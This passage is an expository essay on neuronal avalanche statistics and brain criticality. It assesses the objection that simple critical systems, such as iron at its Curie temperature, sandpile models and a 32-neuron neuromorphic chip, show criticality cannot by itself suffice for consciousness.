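# Avalanche statistics and machine consciousness: the objection from simple critical systems

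## What neuronal avalanches and criticality are

A neuronal avalanche is a burst of activity that spreads from one group of neurons to others and then dies out, with silence before and after it. Most avalanches are tiny, but a few spread across the whole recorded area. Since 2003, neuroscientists have collected statistics on them, mainly to find out whether nervous tissue operates at criticality. A system is critical when it is at the boundary between two phases. In nervous tissue, the boundary is between activity that dies out and activity that keeps growing. Some researchers also link criticality to consciousness, while critics of that link point out that magnets and model sandpiles show the same statistics.

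### Phases and critical points

A phase is a characteristic way that a system with many parts behaves, and a phase transition is a change from one phase to another as some outside condition varies. Criticality occurs at transitions where the new behaviour grows continuously from zero, unlike the melting of ice, which is abrupt.

The standard example is iron. Its atoms act as small magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, while heat flips them at random. Above about 770 °C, the Curie temperature, the flipping keeps the atoms from lining up overall, so the iron has no overall magnetism. Well below it, nearly all the atoms point the same way. As the metal cools towards the Curie temperature, patches of aligned atoms form and merge. Cocchi, Gollo and colleagues (2017) explain in *Criticality in the brain* that at the Curie temperature these merging events have no characteristic size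 and occasionally spread through the whole piece. Physicists call the temperature the control parameter and the overall magnetism the order parameter. The critical point is the value of the control parameter at which the order parameter first becomes nonzero.

*Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems* (Hesse and Gross, 2014) describes a neural counterpart with almost no biological detail. Each unit in a large network has z outgoing links on average. An active unit activates each unit it links to with probability p, then falls silent. The critical point is pz = 1. All activity eventually stops if pz is below 1, while above 1 a steady fraction 1 − 1/(pz) of the units stays active, which is a fifth at pz = 1.25 and half at pz = 2.

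Only an infinite network has such a sharp point. In a finite network, such as any brain or chip, the corner in the curve is rounded, and the system behaves much like a critical one in a narrow range around it. So "critical" in neuroscience nearly always means "close enough to critical". The word also covers other boundaries, such as those between order and chaos or between steady and oscillating activity. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, regard the relation among these boundaries as an open question. Avalanche statistics bear most directly on the boundary between activity dying out and running away.

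### Power laws

At a critical point, burst sizes follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a burst of size s is proportional to s^(−α), where α is a fixed exponent. With α = 3/2, a burst ten times larger is about 32 times rarer. Power laws are called "scale-free" because this ratio is the same whether the sizes compared are 1 and 10 or 1,000 and 10,000. Muñoz (2017), in *Colloquium*, notes that power laws are the only distributions that keep their form when the unit of measurement changes. On logarithmic axes, they form a straight line with slope −α.

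Power laws are usually contrasted with exponential distributions, which have a typical size. If burst sizes followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, a burst of 100 would be about 8,000 times rarer than a burst of 10, and a burst of 1,000 would never appear in any recording. Under a power law, a burst of 1,000 would appear in a reasonably long recording.

### The branching process

The simplest mathematical model of an avalanche is the branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry William Watson studied in Victorian England to understand why prominent families die out. It starts with one event. Each event triggers a random number of further events, independently of the others, and the average number triggered is the branching parameter, m. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, compare the process to dominoes arranged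 in a tree instead of a row, where each falling piece may knock over several others or none.

After t generations the expected number of new events is m^t. For m below 1, the mean size of the whole avalanche is therefore

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m),

which comes to 50 events at m = 0.98 and 100 at m = 0.99. The sum has no limit at m = 1. Oddly, every avalanche still ends: extinction is certain for all m up to and including 1 (leaving aside the trivial case in which each event triggers exactly one other). The mean is infinite only because the rare large avalanches are so very large. Above 1, some avalanches never stop.

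The exponent for avalanche sizes at m = 1 can be derived by counting the events whose consequences have not yet been worked out. The count starts at one, and working through an event removes it from the count and adds however many events it triggers. When m = 1, the count stays the same on average, so it follows a random walk without drift. The avalanche ends when the count reaches zero, and its size is the number of steps this takes. Muñoz shows that the time such a walk takes to return to its starting level follows a power law with exponent 3/2, and avalanche sizes have the same exponent.

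The duration exponent follows from each generation containing one event on average across all avalanches. Most avalanches end long before generation t, so those still running must average more than one event in that generation. In a critical process, that average grows in proportion to t, so the share of avalanches still running must shrink as 1/t. The share that ends in generation t then falls as 1/t², which gives an exponent of 2. An avalanche that lasts T generations with roughly T events in each has about T² events in total, so mean size grows as the square of duration.

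In a process slightly below the critical point, avalanche sizes still follow the 3/2 law up to a cutoff of the order of 1/(1 − m)², which is in the thousands at m = 0.98. An experimenter with 60 electrodes would struggle to tell this process from a critical one by avalanche sizes alone.

### The sandpile

A branching process is critical only if m is exactly 1, and nobody tunes m in nature. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) proposed a model that reaches the critical state through local rules, without outside tuning, which they called self-organized criticality.

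Their model is a square grid in which every cell holds some number of grains. A grain falls on a cell. Any cell that reaches the threshold of four grains topples and loses four grains, one to each neighbour. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost. The next grain falls only after every cell is below the threshold. The threshold of four follows the convention in *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017). In the original paper, cells topple when they exceed a threshold, but Bak and colleagues remark that changing the threshold only shifts the number of grains in every cell.

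Take a 3 by 3 grid with 3 grains in every cell and add one grain at the centre:

```
3 3 3      3 4 3      5 0 5      1 3 1
3 4 3  →   4 0 4  →   0 4 0  →   3 0 3
3 3 3      3 4 3      5 0 5      1 3 1
```

The centre topples and brings its four neighbours to 4. These four topple together, each sending one grain back to the centre, one to each of two corners and one over the edge. The centre is now at 4 again and the corners are at 5, so all five cells topple, and each corner loses two grains over the edge. The grid is then stable. The avalanche had 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 topplings in three rounds, and 4 + 8 = 12 of the 28 grains left the grid. A second grain at the centre would cause no topplings, and a grain on the middle cell of one side would cause only one. The same small disturbance can have no effect or reach every cell, depending on where it lands and how earlier avalanches left the grid.

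The pile organizes itself because grains can leave only through avalanches. When most cells are well below the threshold, avalanches stay small and grains accumulate, but when too many cells are close to it, avalanches run to the edge and carry grains off. Dhar argues in *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models* that large avalanches must occur. Every grain eventually has to leave, and on a grid of side L it needs on average at least on the order of L moves to reach the edge. The mean number of topplings per added grain must therefore grow without limit as the grid grows.

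The model needs grains to be added very slowly, so that each avalanche finishes before the next grain arrives. Some physicists object that this amounts to tuning the feeding rate to zero. Dhar treats that as a dispute about words, since slow feeding is common in nature. The sandpile is also a mathematical model, and careful experiments with real sand do not find its power law, because real sand tends to build up and then collapse in large, nearly periodic slides. Long-grained rice fits the power law better.

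### From a recording to a list of avalanches

In the model, one can see which cell toppled which, but an experimenter with a dish of neurons has only voltage traces from which to construct the avalanches. John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz did this in 2003, in the experiment that began the work on neuronal avalanches. They grew slices of rat somatosensory cortex for about four weeks on a square array of 60 electrodes, 0.2 mm apart, and recorded the spontaneous activity of seven cultures for 70 hours in all.

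The procedure has three steps, which later groups have kept with small changes. First, researchers count an event whenever the voltage at an electrode dips further below its baseline than noise plausibly would (roughly three standard deviations), and they time the event at the lowest point of the dip. Second, they divide time into bins a few milliseconds wide and mark a bin as active if any electrode had an event in it. Third, they use empty bins to separate one avalanche from the next. *Scaling properties of neuronal avalanches are consistent with critical dynamics* (Plenz and Chialvo, 2009) defines an avalanche as an unbroken run of active bins with at least one empty bin on either side. Its size is the number of active electrodes, or the sum of their voltages, and its duration is the length of the run.

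If eight successive bins contain 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0 events, they hold two avalanches, one of size 6 that lasts three bins and one of size 1. If the bins are twice as wide, the counts become 2, 4, 1 and 0, which form a single avalanche of size 7. Beggs and Plenz found that wider bins gave a shallower slope and narrower bins a steeper one. They chose the average interval between successive events anywhere on the array, about 4 ms, which can be justified physically as the time activity takes to travel from one electrode to the next.

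At that width the sizes followed a power law with exponent 1.50. The distribution of durations began with an exponent close to 2, then fell off faster. The experimenters estimated the branching parameter from the first two bins of each avalanche. It was 1.04 when the avalanche began at one electrode and 0.90 when it began at several. All three measures are close to their values in a critical branching process. Slices freshly cut from adult rats and stimulated with drugs gave the same size exponent over a shorter range. When the experimenters added picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition between neurons, the power law broke down, and the cultures produced either very small events or events that involved the whole array, as epileptic tissue does.

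These results agree impressively well for one preparation, but it is less clear how far they carry over to a living brain. Wilting and Priesemann point out that a working cortex is never silent for several milliseconds, so empty bins appear there only because the bins are very short, the threshold is high or the electrodes record few of the neurons. In their survey, coarse signals that pool many neurons often show power laws in living animals, while the firing of individual neurons in awake animals typically does not. Their own method doesn't use avalanches, and instead estimates m from how slowly the overall activity loses its correlation with its own past. In living animals it puts m between 0.94 and 0.998, consistently across species and brain areas, which is close to critical but still in the range where activity dies out. By the formula 1/(1 − m), one event in such a cortex would set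 off a cascade of between 17 and 500 events on average.

### The avalanche criteria

To show that a system is critical, researchers usually run some or all of five tests on its bursts, known here as the avalanche criteria. Some of these tests are much stronger than others.

The weakest is that a power law should fit the sizes and durations better than an exponential does. A straight-looking line on logarithmic axes is poor evidence of a power law, since several other distributions also look straight over a limited range. The accepted practice is to compare the likelihood of the data under each candidate. Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011) did this in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, and the power law fit better than the exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions. Shuffling the recorded events across time and electrodes destroys the power law,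 which at least shows that it comes from how the events relate to each other.

A match with the expected exponents, 3/2 for size and 2 for duration, is stronger evidence of criticality. These values hold for a family of systems. According to *Neuronal avalanche dynamics indicates different universality classes in neuronal cultures*, almost all models of self-organized criticality reduce to a critical branching process if activity never returns to a unit it has already visited. Activity does return on a flat grid, and the exponents differ. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld measured a size exponent of about 1 in the two-dimensional sandpile. A mismatch therefore does not rule out criticality, which makes the criterion rather loose. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, doubt that the exact value means much, because many studies of neural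 avalanches have found values other than 3/2.

The relation between exponents avoids this difficulty, because it holds whatever the individual values are. Write τ for the size exponent and α for the duration exponent, and suppose that avalanches of duration T have a mean size proportional to T^γ. The share of avalanches that last longer than T falls as T^(−(α−1)). The share larger than s falls as s^(−(τ−1)). If long avalanches are the large ones, these are the same avalanches, and it follows that

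(α − 1)/(τ − 1) = γ.

For the branching process this gives (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2, which agrees with the growth of size as T². The test has some value because one can also measure γ separately, by plotting mean size against duration, and check whether the two numbers agree. *The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality* notes that γ would be 1 if units fired independently at a constant rate. But the derivation doesn't assume a critical point, and Sipling and colleagues stress that the relation holds for anything scale-free, critical or not.

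The shape collapse test uses an avalanche's activity over time, while the other tests use only its totals. Researchers average the activity at each moment across all avalanches of a given duration, then rescale the curves for different durations to a common length and height. In a critical system, the rescaled curves should match. For a branching process, the common curve is a parabola, and avalanches that last twice as long have twice the peak activity on average. Hesse and Gross consider this collapse, together with exponents that fit the relation, a strong indicator of criticality. They cite an experiment on cultured neurons in which only the cultures that developed into critical states showed the collapse.

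The last test is finite-size scaling. In a critical system, only the size of the system limits an avalanche, so the largest avalanches should grow with it in a predictable way. In *Self-organized criticality*, a longer paper on the same models, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) found that avalanche sizes began to depart from the power law at a cutoff of around 70 on a 20 by 20 grid and around 200 on a 50 by 50 grid. They also found that the duration curves for four grid sizes merged into one after rescaling. A system with a built-in typical avalanche size would fail this test because its cutoff would stay the same as the grid grew. The test is harder to run properly in tissue. Beggs and Plenz saw the cutoff move when they analysed only half or a quarter of their electrodes, but this changed how much of the culture they observed while the culture itself stayed the same size.

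All five criteria detect scale invariance, which critical systems share with some non-critical ones. Direct proof of criticality would be a phase diagram, made by varying the control parameter and measuring where the order parameter becomes nonzero. The picrotoxin experiment is a small step towards this. Hesse and Gross say it is hard to imagine how one would vary the connectivity of a whole brain.

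### What peaks near the critical point

The idea has attracted attention partly because, in models, several properties that seem useful for processing information reach their maximum at or near the critical point. Beggs and Plenz simulated small layered networks of on-off units, with 6 to 14 units in a layer, and measured how much the output pattern revealed about the input. This amount peaked at a branching parameter of about 1.1, and the peak moved closer to 1 as the layers grew. The peak is near the critical point because, well below it, the signal fades before reaching the last layer, and, well above it, almost any input turns on nearly every output unit.

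Other modellers have found that the range of stimulus strengths a network can tell apart, the amount of information it stores, and the number of semi-stable activity patterns it can settle into all peak at the critical point. Memory also lengthens as a network approaches that point. In Hesse and Gross's network, a small disturbance below the critical point loses half its strength in a time proportional to 1/(1 − pz), so moving from pz = 0.9 to pz = 0.99 makes its trace last ten times as long. Several theories also attribute a large repertoire of states and system-wide correlations to a conscious brain, which is much of the reason criticality appeals to consciousness researchers.

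The same mathematics also implies drawbacks, according to Wilting and Priesemann. Responses to an identical stimulus vary most at the critical point, which makes them less specific and less reliable. The slow decay that provides memory also delays the network's readiness for new input. They suspect that a cortex works better slightly below the critical point, where small adjustments can trade sensitivity against reliability as the task requires.

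## The claim that criticality suffices for consciousness and the objection from simple systems

### The ConCrit framework

In *The ConCrit framework*, Algom and Shriki (2026) base a theory of consciousness on properties that peak near the critical point. They argue that a network close to criticality has richer internal representations and is more sensitive to its own state, and that these properties match what leading theories of consciousness already require. They conclude that a system capable of conscious experience is more likely to be conscious near criticality and tends to lose consciousness as it moves away.

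*From structure to experience*, an October 2026 follow-up paper by Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues, contains a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. In the weak version, being closer to criticality makes conscious experience more likely or more intense. In the strong version, criticality is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so no significant change in a conscious state can occur without a measurable change in the system's distance from its critical point.

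Algom and colleagues apply both versions only to biological systems, such as the human brain, whose consciousness researchers can assess independently, using behaviour and clinical signs. They do not claim that criticality is the only route to consciousness, and they leave open whether an artificial critical system could be even minimally conscious. If criticality were necessary for consciousness everywhere, there could be no other route, so the strong version can treat it as necessary only in the biological systems they have in mind.

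They predict that consciousness will fade when deep sleep, anaesthesia or brain injury moves the brain away from the critical point in either direction, and become richer when a moderate dose of a psychedelic moves the brain closer. A high dose may push the brain past the critical point and undo some of the effect. They also expect higher-order areas of the cortex, which combine information over long distances and periods, to be closer to criticality than lower-order areas and to contribute more to consciousness.

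### Earlier proposals

The idea is older than ConCrit. In *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, Walter and Hinterberger (2022) found 71 publications on the subject from 1998 to 2021, of which only 16 reported human data and seven animal data. Several of the best-known proposals do not go as far as claiming that criticality is enough for consciousness.

Werner (2011), in *Consciousness Viewed in the Framework of Brain Phase Space Dynamics*, described consciousness as a collective achievement of the brain's dynamics. A system that goes through a phase transition can acquire a new level of organization with its own laws. Werner suggested that subjective experience is such a level, and that it arises from phase transitions in the brain, body and environment taken together. Werner also insisted that persons are conscious, not brains. On this view, a critical network with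 no body and no environment to act in would hardly qualify as conscious.

*Life at the edge* (Chialvo, 2018) starts from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's view that a conscious brain must combine information from its parts while keeping the parts distinct. In a magnet, integration and distinctness balance only near the critical point, between full alignment and disorder. Chialvo therefore identified the conscious state of a brain with its critical state, but added that he was "not implying (at all) that any system that is critical is also conscious". He claimed only that criticality is necessary for the balance Tononi describes.

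Tagliazucchi (2017), in *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology*, simulated activity spreading through a map of the brain's connections. He was similarly cautious, calling critical activity a possible key component of the brain's dynamics during conscious access. He also pointed to experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the head sets off a long, complex response in an awake brain but only a brief one in an unconscious brain. This difference would be expected if the awake brain were close to its critical point, because a system responds most strongly to a disturbance there.

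These proposals disagree about where ordinary wakefulness lies. Chialvo places it at the critical point, with anaesthesia below and hallucinogens above. Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues proposed the entropic brain hypothesis in 2014, and it is the most cited work in the field according to Walter and Hinterberger. In its original form, psychedelics bring the brain closer to the critical point than it is in normal waking life, as they do in ConCrit. If Chialvo is right, a person on a hallucinogen is still vividly conscious even though their brain has left the critical point. Criticality could then be necessary for consciousness, as the strong version of ConCrit claims, only if "critical" covered a fairly wide range.

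### Sufficiency within a system and across systems

Criticality could be sufficient for consciousness within a system, meaning that a system already known to be capable of consciousness is conscious whenever it is critical. Similarly, flipping a switch is enough to light a lamp that is plugged in and has a working bulb, but flipping a switch connected to nothing produces no light. Sufficiency across systems is the much bolder claim that anything critical is conscious.

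Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, also distinguish a "core" neural correlate of consciousness from a constituent of a conscious experience. A core correlate is the part of the brain's activity that distinguishes one conscious state from another, and it is sufficient only in combination with certain enabling conditions. A constituent is necessary and sufficient for the experience. If criticality is sufficient only within a brain, it is at most a core correlate, and one still has to identify the enabling conditions, a task Algom and colleagues leave to future work.

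With its limits in place, the strong version of ConCrit requires only that criticality be sufficient for consciousness within a given system. It rules out any change in a brain's conscious state without a change in the brain's distance from criticality. So if a brain is ever conscious when critical, it must be conscious whenever it is critical, but this implies nothing about whether a chip or a magnet is conscious.

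The predictions about sleep, anaesthesia and psychedelics test this narrower claim. An anaesthetized patient whose cortex stayed critical would count against it. But even if criticality matched consciousness perfectly in every human brain, that would not show that criticality suffices for consciousness in all systems. Human brains also share living neurons, a body and much specific wiring, and consciousness might require any of these too. Concluding that a machine is conscious simply because it is critical requires the broader claim that criticality suffices in all systems.

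### The objection

The simple-system objection is directed at sufficiency across systems:

1. If criticality suffices across systems, every critical system is conscious.
2. A certain simple device is critical.
3. That device is not conscious.
4. Therefore, criticality does not suffice across systems.

The argument is valid, so anyone who claims that criticality suffices for consciousness in all systems has to deny either that the device is critical or that it is unconscious. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and there are several candidates, including a chip with 32 artificial neurons, a sandpile model running on a computer, and a piece of iron at its Curie temperature.

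The iron's criticality is the hardest to dispute, because physicists can measure its phase diagram directly. For a chip, they usually rely on the avalanche criteria, which some non-critical systems also meet. A defender might reply that the theory was only ever about networks whose units pass activity to one another, as neurons do and atoms of iron do not. But the defender would then be adding a requirement beyond criticality, and so conceding that criticality alone is not enough for consciousness.

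### The small network argument

The objection takes its form from *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007). For each mechanism that neuroscientists had proposed as the basis of consciousness, the paper describes a very small network that has the mechanism but that few people would call conscious. The paper does not discuss criticality, so applying its argument to criticality is an extension.

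| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which activity feeds back to where it came from | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Synchronized firing | Three interconnected neurons that fire together |
| Winner-take-all competition, in which the neuron with the strongest input silences its rivals | Seven neurons: three competitors, three inputs and one that controls vigilance |
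| A closed loop of perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as a sensing neuron connected to one that switches a heater |

If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, the two connected neurons are conscious. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add another requirement to the theory, and Herzog and colleagues argue that the usual additions do not help. A network can have attention, in the sense these models use, with one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Requiring cognition does not help either, because a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 more accurately than most people do, presumably without being conscious. As for complexity, they say a network of nine neurons can meet one published criterion.

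Herzog and colleagues do not conclude that the mechanisms are irrelevant. A person becomes aware of a stimulus only after several hundred milliseconds, and a single neuron cannot hold a signal for that long, so the brain needs recurrent connections to sustain it. Recurrence may therefore be one of several conditions that are jointly sufficient for consciousness, none of them redundant. Criticality could have the same role. The argument also does not count against the claim that a mechanism is necessary but not sufficient. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that Stephen Grossberg, who proposed that all conscious states are resonant states, had not claimed that all resonant states are conscious. Chialvo likewise has not claimed that all critical systems are conscious, so a critical chip is not a counterexample to his view.

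Unlike the mechanisms in the table, criticality needs many units. Two neurons are enough for a fully recurrent network, but even three are too few to produce bursts on every scale. If each fires at most once in a burst, the only possible sizes are 1, 2 and 3, which is too narrow a range for fitting a power law. The counterexamples therefore cannot be as small as those of Herzog and colleagues, but they can still be simple, with identical parts that all follow one short rule, like the cells in a sandpile model.

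The difference matters for a reply by the theorist John Taylor, who published a commentary on the argument in 2007. The blog post *The Small Network Argument* (2009) quotes his version of the criterion, in which a neural model of consciousness is suspect if it works with only about 10 to 100 neurons. Taylor called it disturbing that "a whole raft" of models failed. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) reports that he also held that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons. A minimum size might exclude the 32-neuron chip, which falls within Taylor's suspect range, but it would not exclude sandpiles, because a programmer can make the grid as large as the computer allows.

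Doerig and colleagues made the small-network argument one of four tests for any theory of consciousness. If a theory implies that a network of fewer than ten neurons is conscious, its defenders must either add a requirement that excludes the network or accept that it is conscious. Doerig and colleagues warn that the added requirement may explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism does. If a criticality theory added a requirement to exclude the sandpile, that requirement might be more important to the theory than criticality.

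### Accepting consciousness in simple systems

No experiment shows that the chip is unconscious. Herzog and colleagues say only that one would not like to assign consciousness to their networks, which is a judgment about plausibility. Experiments on consciousness compare cases in which a person perceives something with cases in which the same person does not. In visual masking, for example, a second image shown just after the first can make the first invisible, and participants report whether they saw it. Doerig and colleagues point out that small networks offer no such comparisons, so data cannot be used to determine which of them, if any, are conscious.

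The objection has force even if we are not certain that the chip is critical or that it lacks consciousness. If criticality suffices for consciousness in all systems and the chip is critical, then the chip is conscious. The probability that criticality suffices can therefore be no higher than the probability that the chip is conscious plus the probability that it is not critical. Someone who gives the chip a 1% chance of being conscious and a 95% chance of being critical can give at most a 6% probability to the claim that criticality suffices in all systems. Iron at its Curie temperature is almost certainly critical, so a 1% chance that it is conscious lowers the limit to about 1%.

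A defender can accept that simple systems have a trace of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues attribute this reply to Victor Lamme, a leading proponent of recurrent processing, for whom even a small network has some almost vanishing consciousness. The reply is a form of panpsychism, the view that all or most things have some degree of mind. It is consistent, but its defenders still need a rule for exactly which systems are conscious, and Doerig and colleagues object that any such rule is arbitrary without data on simple systems to constrain it.

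Algom and colleagues develop a related view from the 17th-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that mind and body are one thing under two descriptions, so every state of a body has a corresponding idea. They accordingly define consciousness broadly, as any mental aspect of any bodily activity. On this view, even a stone has a mental side, but it is impoverished and lacks reflective awareness because the stone's body is so simple. Algom and colleagues also address what Spinoza scholars call the "pancreas problem", the question of why no one is aware of what their pancreas is doing if every bodily state has an idea. They reply that the ideas exist, but the activity of such organs is too far from criticality for those ideas to become part of a person's reflective awareness.

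Under such a broad definition, the chip is conscious. But so is a stone, which is not critical, so criticality is no longer necessary for consciousness, and it is sufficient only in the trivial sense that everything is conscious anyway. The objection still applies to reflective awareness, which is closer to what people want to know about a machine. Algom and colleagues match a mind's capacity for reflection to the system's sensitivity to its own earlier states, which peaks at the critical point. They propose this match for complex organisms, whereas Spinoza's principle applies to every body. If the match also applied to every body, tuning a chip to its critical point would increase its capacity for reflection. Restricting the match to organisms avoids that result, but Spinoza's principle gives no reason for the restriction.

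Accepting many small minds also raises the question of how they combine, which philosophers call the combination problem. Herzog and colleagues imagine two networks of three neurons, each with its own consciousness, and ask what would happen if they were connected. The two minds might merge, or they might stay separate, as some researchers believe happens in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. New groups of neurons might also form new minds. Doerig and colleagues add that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain, with more than ten billion, may contain billions of conscious subsystems. A defender must then either find a principled way to pick out the one that is the person or deny that a person has a single consciousness.

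Suppose two separate networks each have a branching parameter of exactly 1, and new links between them let each event trigger, on average, another 0.1 events in the other network. Each event in the joined network now triggers an average of 1.1 events, which makes the network supercritical. If consciousness required criticality everywhere, connecting two conscious networks would tend to make both lose consciousness until the links weakened. A self-organizing network might weaken them by itself, but this is still far from the usual picture of small minds adding up to a larger one.

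### Restricting the claim to systems that researchers can assess

Algom and colleagues can avoid the objection without granting that the chip is conscious, because the chip falls outside the scope of their hypothesis. It is not biological, and no behavioural or clinical test can establish whether it is conscious. They never claimed that every critical system is conscious, so an unconscious chip would not refute their hypothesis. The restriction is also sensible scientific practice, since it limits the hypothesis to cases where evidence could refute it. They note that other leading theories also work within a set of candidate systems without first settling which things can be conscious.

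But a theory restricted in this way also can't be used to judge whether a machine is conscious. Doerig and colleagues propose testing whether a theory can determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious. If it can't, its defenders need a strong argument that only humans can be conscious. Doerig and colleagues compare the problem to explaining Microsoft Word, which runs on several operating systems. The Windows software and hardware are enough to run Word, but describing them doesn't explain what Word is or where else it could run. Similarly, a theory may correctly describe what changes in a person's brain when they fall asleep without helping us judge a machine.

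Doerig and colleagues suspect that some theories cannot pass both tests because their mechanisms are loosely defined. If the mechanism is a straightforward computation, some small network will carry it out. If it is a complex process found only in human brains, the theory offers no way to judge other systems. They wrote before ConCrit appeared, but the dilemma applies to it too. Criticality as physicists define it occurs in iron and sandpiles, while a definition restricted to criticality in brains that a clinician can examine excludes machines. Doerig and colleagues allow that a theory could escape the dilemma by becoming more precise. For ConCrit, that would mean specifying which features of a brain make its criticality matter. Algom and colleagues say that the underlying substrate matters, but do not yet say how.

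Algom and Shriki's original wording, about any "system capable of conscious experience", would at least allow the claim that a machine capable of consciousness is more likely to be conscious near criticality. That claim is of little use while the machine's capability is in doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has a 1% chance of being capable of consciousness, and that criticality raises the chance that a capable system is conscious from 50% to 90%. Learning that the machine is critical then raises the probability that it is conscious from 0.5% to 0.9%. The restricted hypothesis can't be used to rule consciousness out either. Algom and colleagues allow for other routes to consciousness, so a machine far from criticality might still be conscious.

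## Simple devices that meet the avalanche criteria

The simple-system objection requires a device that is both simple and critical. Engineers have built several candidates, usually hoping to improve computing hardware, and even simpler ones are easy to design on paper. The case for calling these devices critical varies a lot in strength and, oddly, is strongest for the simplest ones.

### A chip with 32 neurons

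In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2020) used a prototype of BrainScaleS 2, a neuromorphic chip whose circuits physically imitate neurons, to test whether a network computes better when it is critical.

The prototype has 32 neurons. In each, a capacitor charges as signals arrive and slowly leaks its charge away. When the voltage reaches a threshold of about 554 millivolts, the neuron spikes, and the voltage drops to about 319 millivolts and stays there for 5 milliseconds. That time is on the scale of a biological neuron, and the chip runs about a hundred times faster. Each neuron has 32 synapses, six of them inhibitory. The experimenters choose how many of a neuron's synapses receive random spikes from outside, and the rest carry spikes from neurons on the chip. If all 32 receive outside input, the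 neurons cannot affect each other.

All the synapses start at zero strength and follow the same learning rule. At each update, a synapse loses a little strength and receives a random push that is upward on average. It also weakens whenever the receiving neuron fires shortly before the sending one. When the neurons fire rarely, the upward push strengthens the synapses, until frequent firing makes these spike pairs common enough to weaken them. This homeostatic rule keeps each neuron at about 20 spikes per second.

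The rule contains no target for the branching parameter m, but it pushes m towards 1 when outside input is scarce. In the model that Cramer and colleagues use, each spike triggers m more in the next time step, and the input adds h spikes directly. If the network averages a spikes per step, a steady average requires

a = ma + h, or m = 1 − h/a.

m is 0.8 if the input directly causes a fifth of all spikes and 0.98 if it causes a fiftieth. Because the learning rule keeps the activity (a) roughly constant, reducing the input lowers h and raises m. The formula also implies that m stays below 1 in any network with steady activity and some input.

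For each level of input, the experimenters ran the network 100 times with different random seeds. They let the synapses adapt for 625 seconds, froze them, and recorded for 104 seconds. When about a quarter of the synapses carried outside input, the activity came in irregular bursts whose sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, with an exponent near 1.5.

Avalanche sizes can span two orders of magnitude with only 32 neurons because size is the number of spikes, and a neuron can fire more than once in a burst. At 20 spikes per second each, the neurons together fire about 640 times a second. The bins are as wide as the average interval between spikes, so they last about 1.6 ms. A neuron can fire again after 5 ms, or about three bins, so it can rejoin a burst that other neurons have kept going. Cramer and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential over sizes from 4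 to 96 spikes, and a burst of 96 is three spikes per neuron on average. If each neuron counted only once, sizes would stop at 32, and the comparison would cover less than one order of magnitude.

They estimated m from how the number of spikes in one 5 ms step predicts the number in the next. As the input fell, m rose towards 1 and the activity stayed correlated with its own past for longer. A branching process with time step δt should have a correlation time of −δt/ln m, which on the chip is about 47 ms at m = 0.9 and 240 ms at m = 0.98. The measured and predicted times had a correlation coefficient of 0.998. With little outside input, the network also reacted most strongly to six extra input spikes and varied most between two runs with identical input. Several measures of information rose as well.

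### Is the chip critical?

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A power law fit the sizes better than an exponential at nearly every level of input, including levels at which m was far below 1, so that test barely distinguishes critical from non-critical settings on this chip. The coefficient of 0.998 shows that a branching process describes the activity well, but the formula for the correlation time applies at any m below 1, so the match could be just as good far from the critical point. The exponent is more informative because it came close to 1.5 only when the input was low.

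Finite-size scaling would be even better evidence, but nobody can add neurons to a finished chip. Cramer and colleagues instead simulated idealized networks of different sizes in software, leaving out the small differences between components found in real circuits. The cutoff of the power law grew as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 (± 0.2), so doubling the network roughly tripled its largest avalanches. The small number of neurons on the chip therefore probably limits its avalanches, though this evidence comes from the simulation. The main text gives no shape collapse and no distribution of avalanche durations, which is needed to check the relation between exponents.

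m always stayed below 1 when the experimenters varied the number of input synapses. When they varied the rate of the input spikes instead, the network crossed the critical point at the lowest rates. The crossing is useful because a value that only approaches 1 from below might level off before any transition.

*Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware* (2022), a later study on BrainScaleS-2 hardware, attributes long correlation times to bistability, in which a network switches between two levels of activity that each tend to last. Such switching also makes activity resemble its recent past, and it does not require a continuous transition. Correlation times alone are therefore a poor basis for calling a chip critical. The learning rule in that study responds to firing rates and differs from the one used on the prototype, so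 the result does not settle what happened in 2020.

Cramer and colleagues conclude that the network organizes itself "as close to a critical state as possible". That seems fair, since it is slightly below the critical point and a network of 32 neurons could hardly get closer. Wilting and Priesemann's estimates put living cortex slightly below the critical point too. A theorist who calls an awake brain critical based on such estimates has no good reason not to call the chip critical. The theorist could ask for the missing tests of avalanche duration and shape, and they are worth running, but the existing results give no particular reason to expect the chip to fail them.

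The chip also shows how strange it would be if criticality were enough to make any system conscious. The experimenters moved the network out of its near-critical setting and back by changing the number of input synapses. Leaving took about 50 seconds of the network's own time, and returning took about 500, or roughly five seconds on the clock. If every critical system were conscious, an operator could make the chip conscious by disconnecting some of its inputs and unconscious by reconnecting them. The setting does affect what the chip can compute. Near the critical point, it was better at adding up the last 25 bits of input and worse at adding up the last five.

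### A sandpile in 384 bytes

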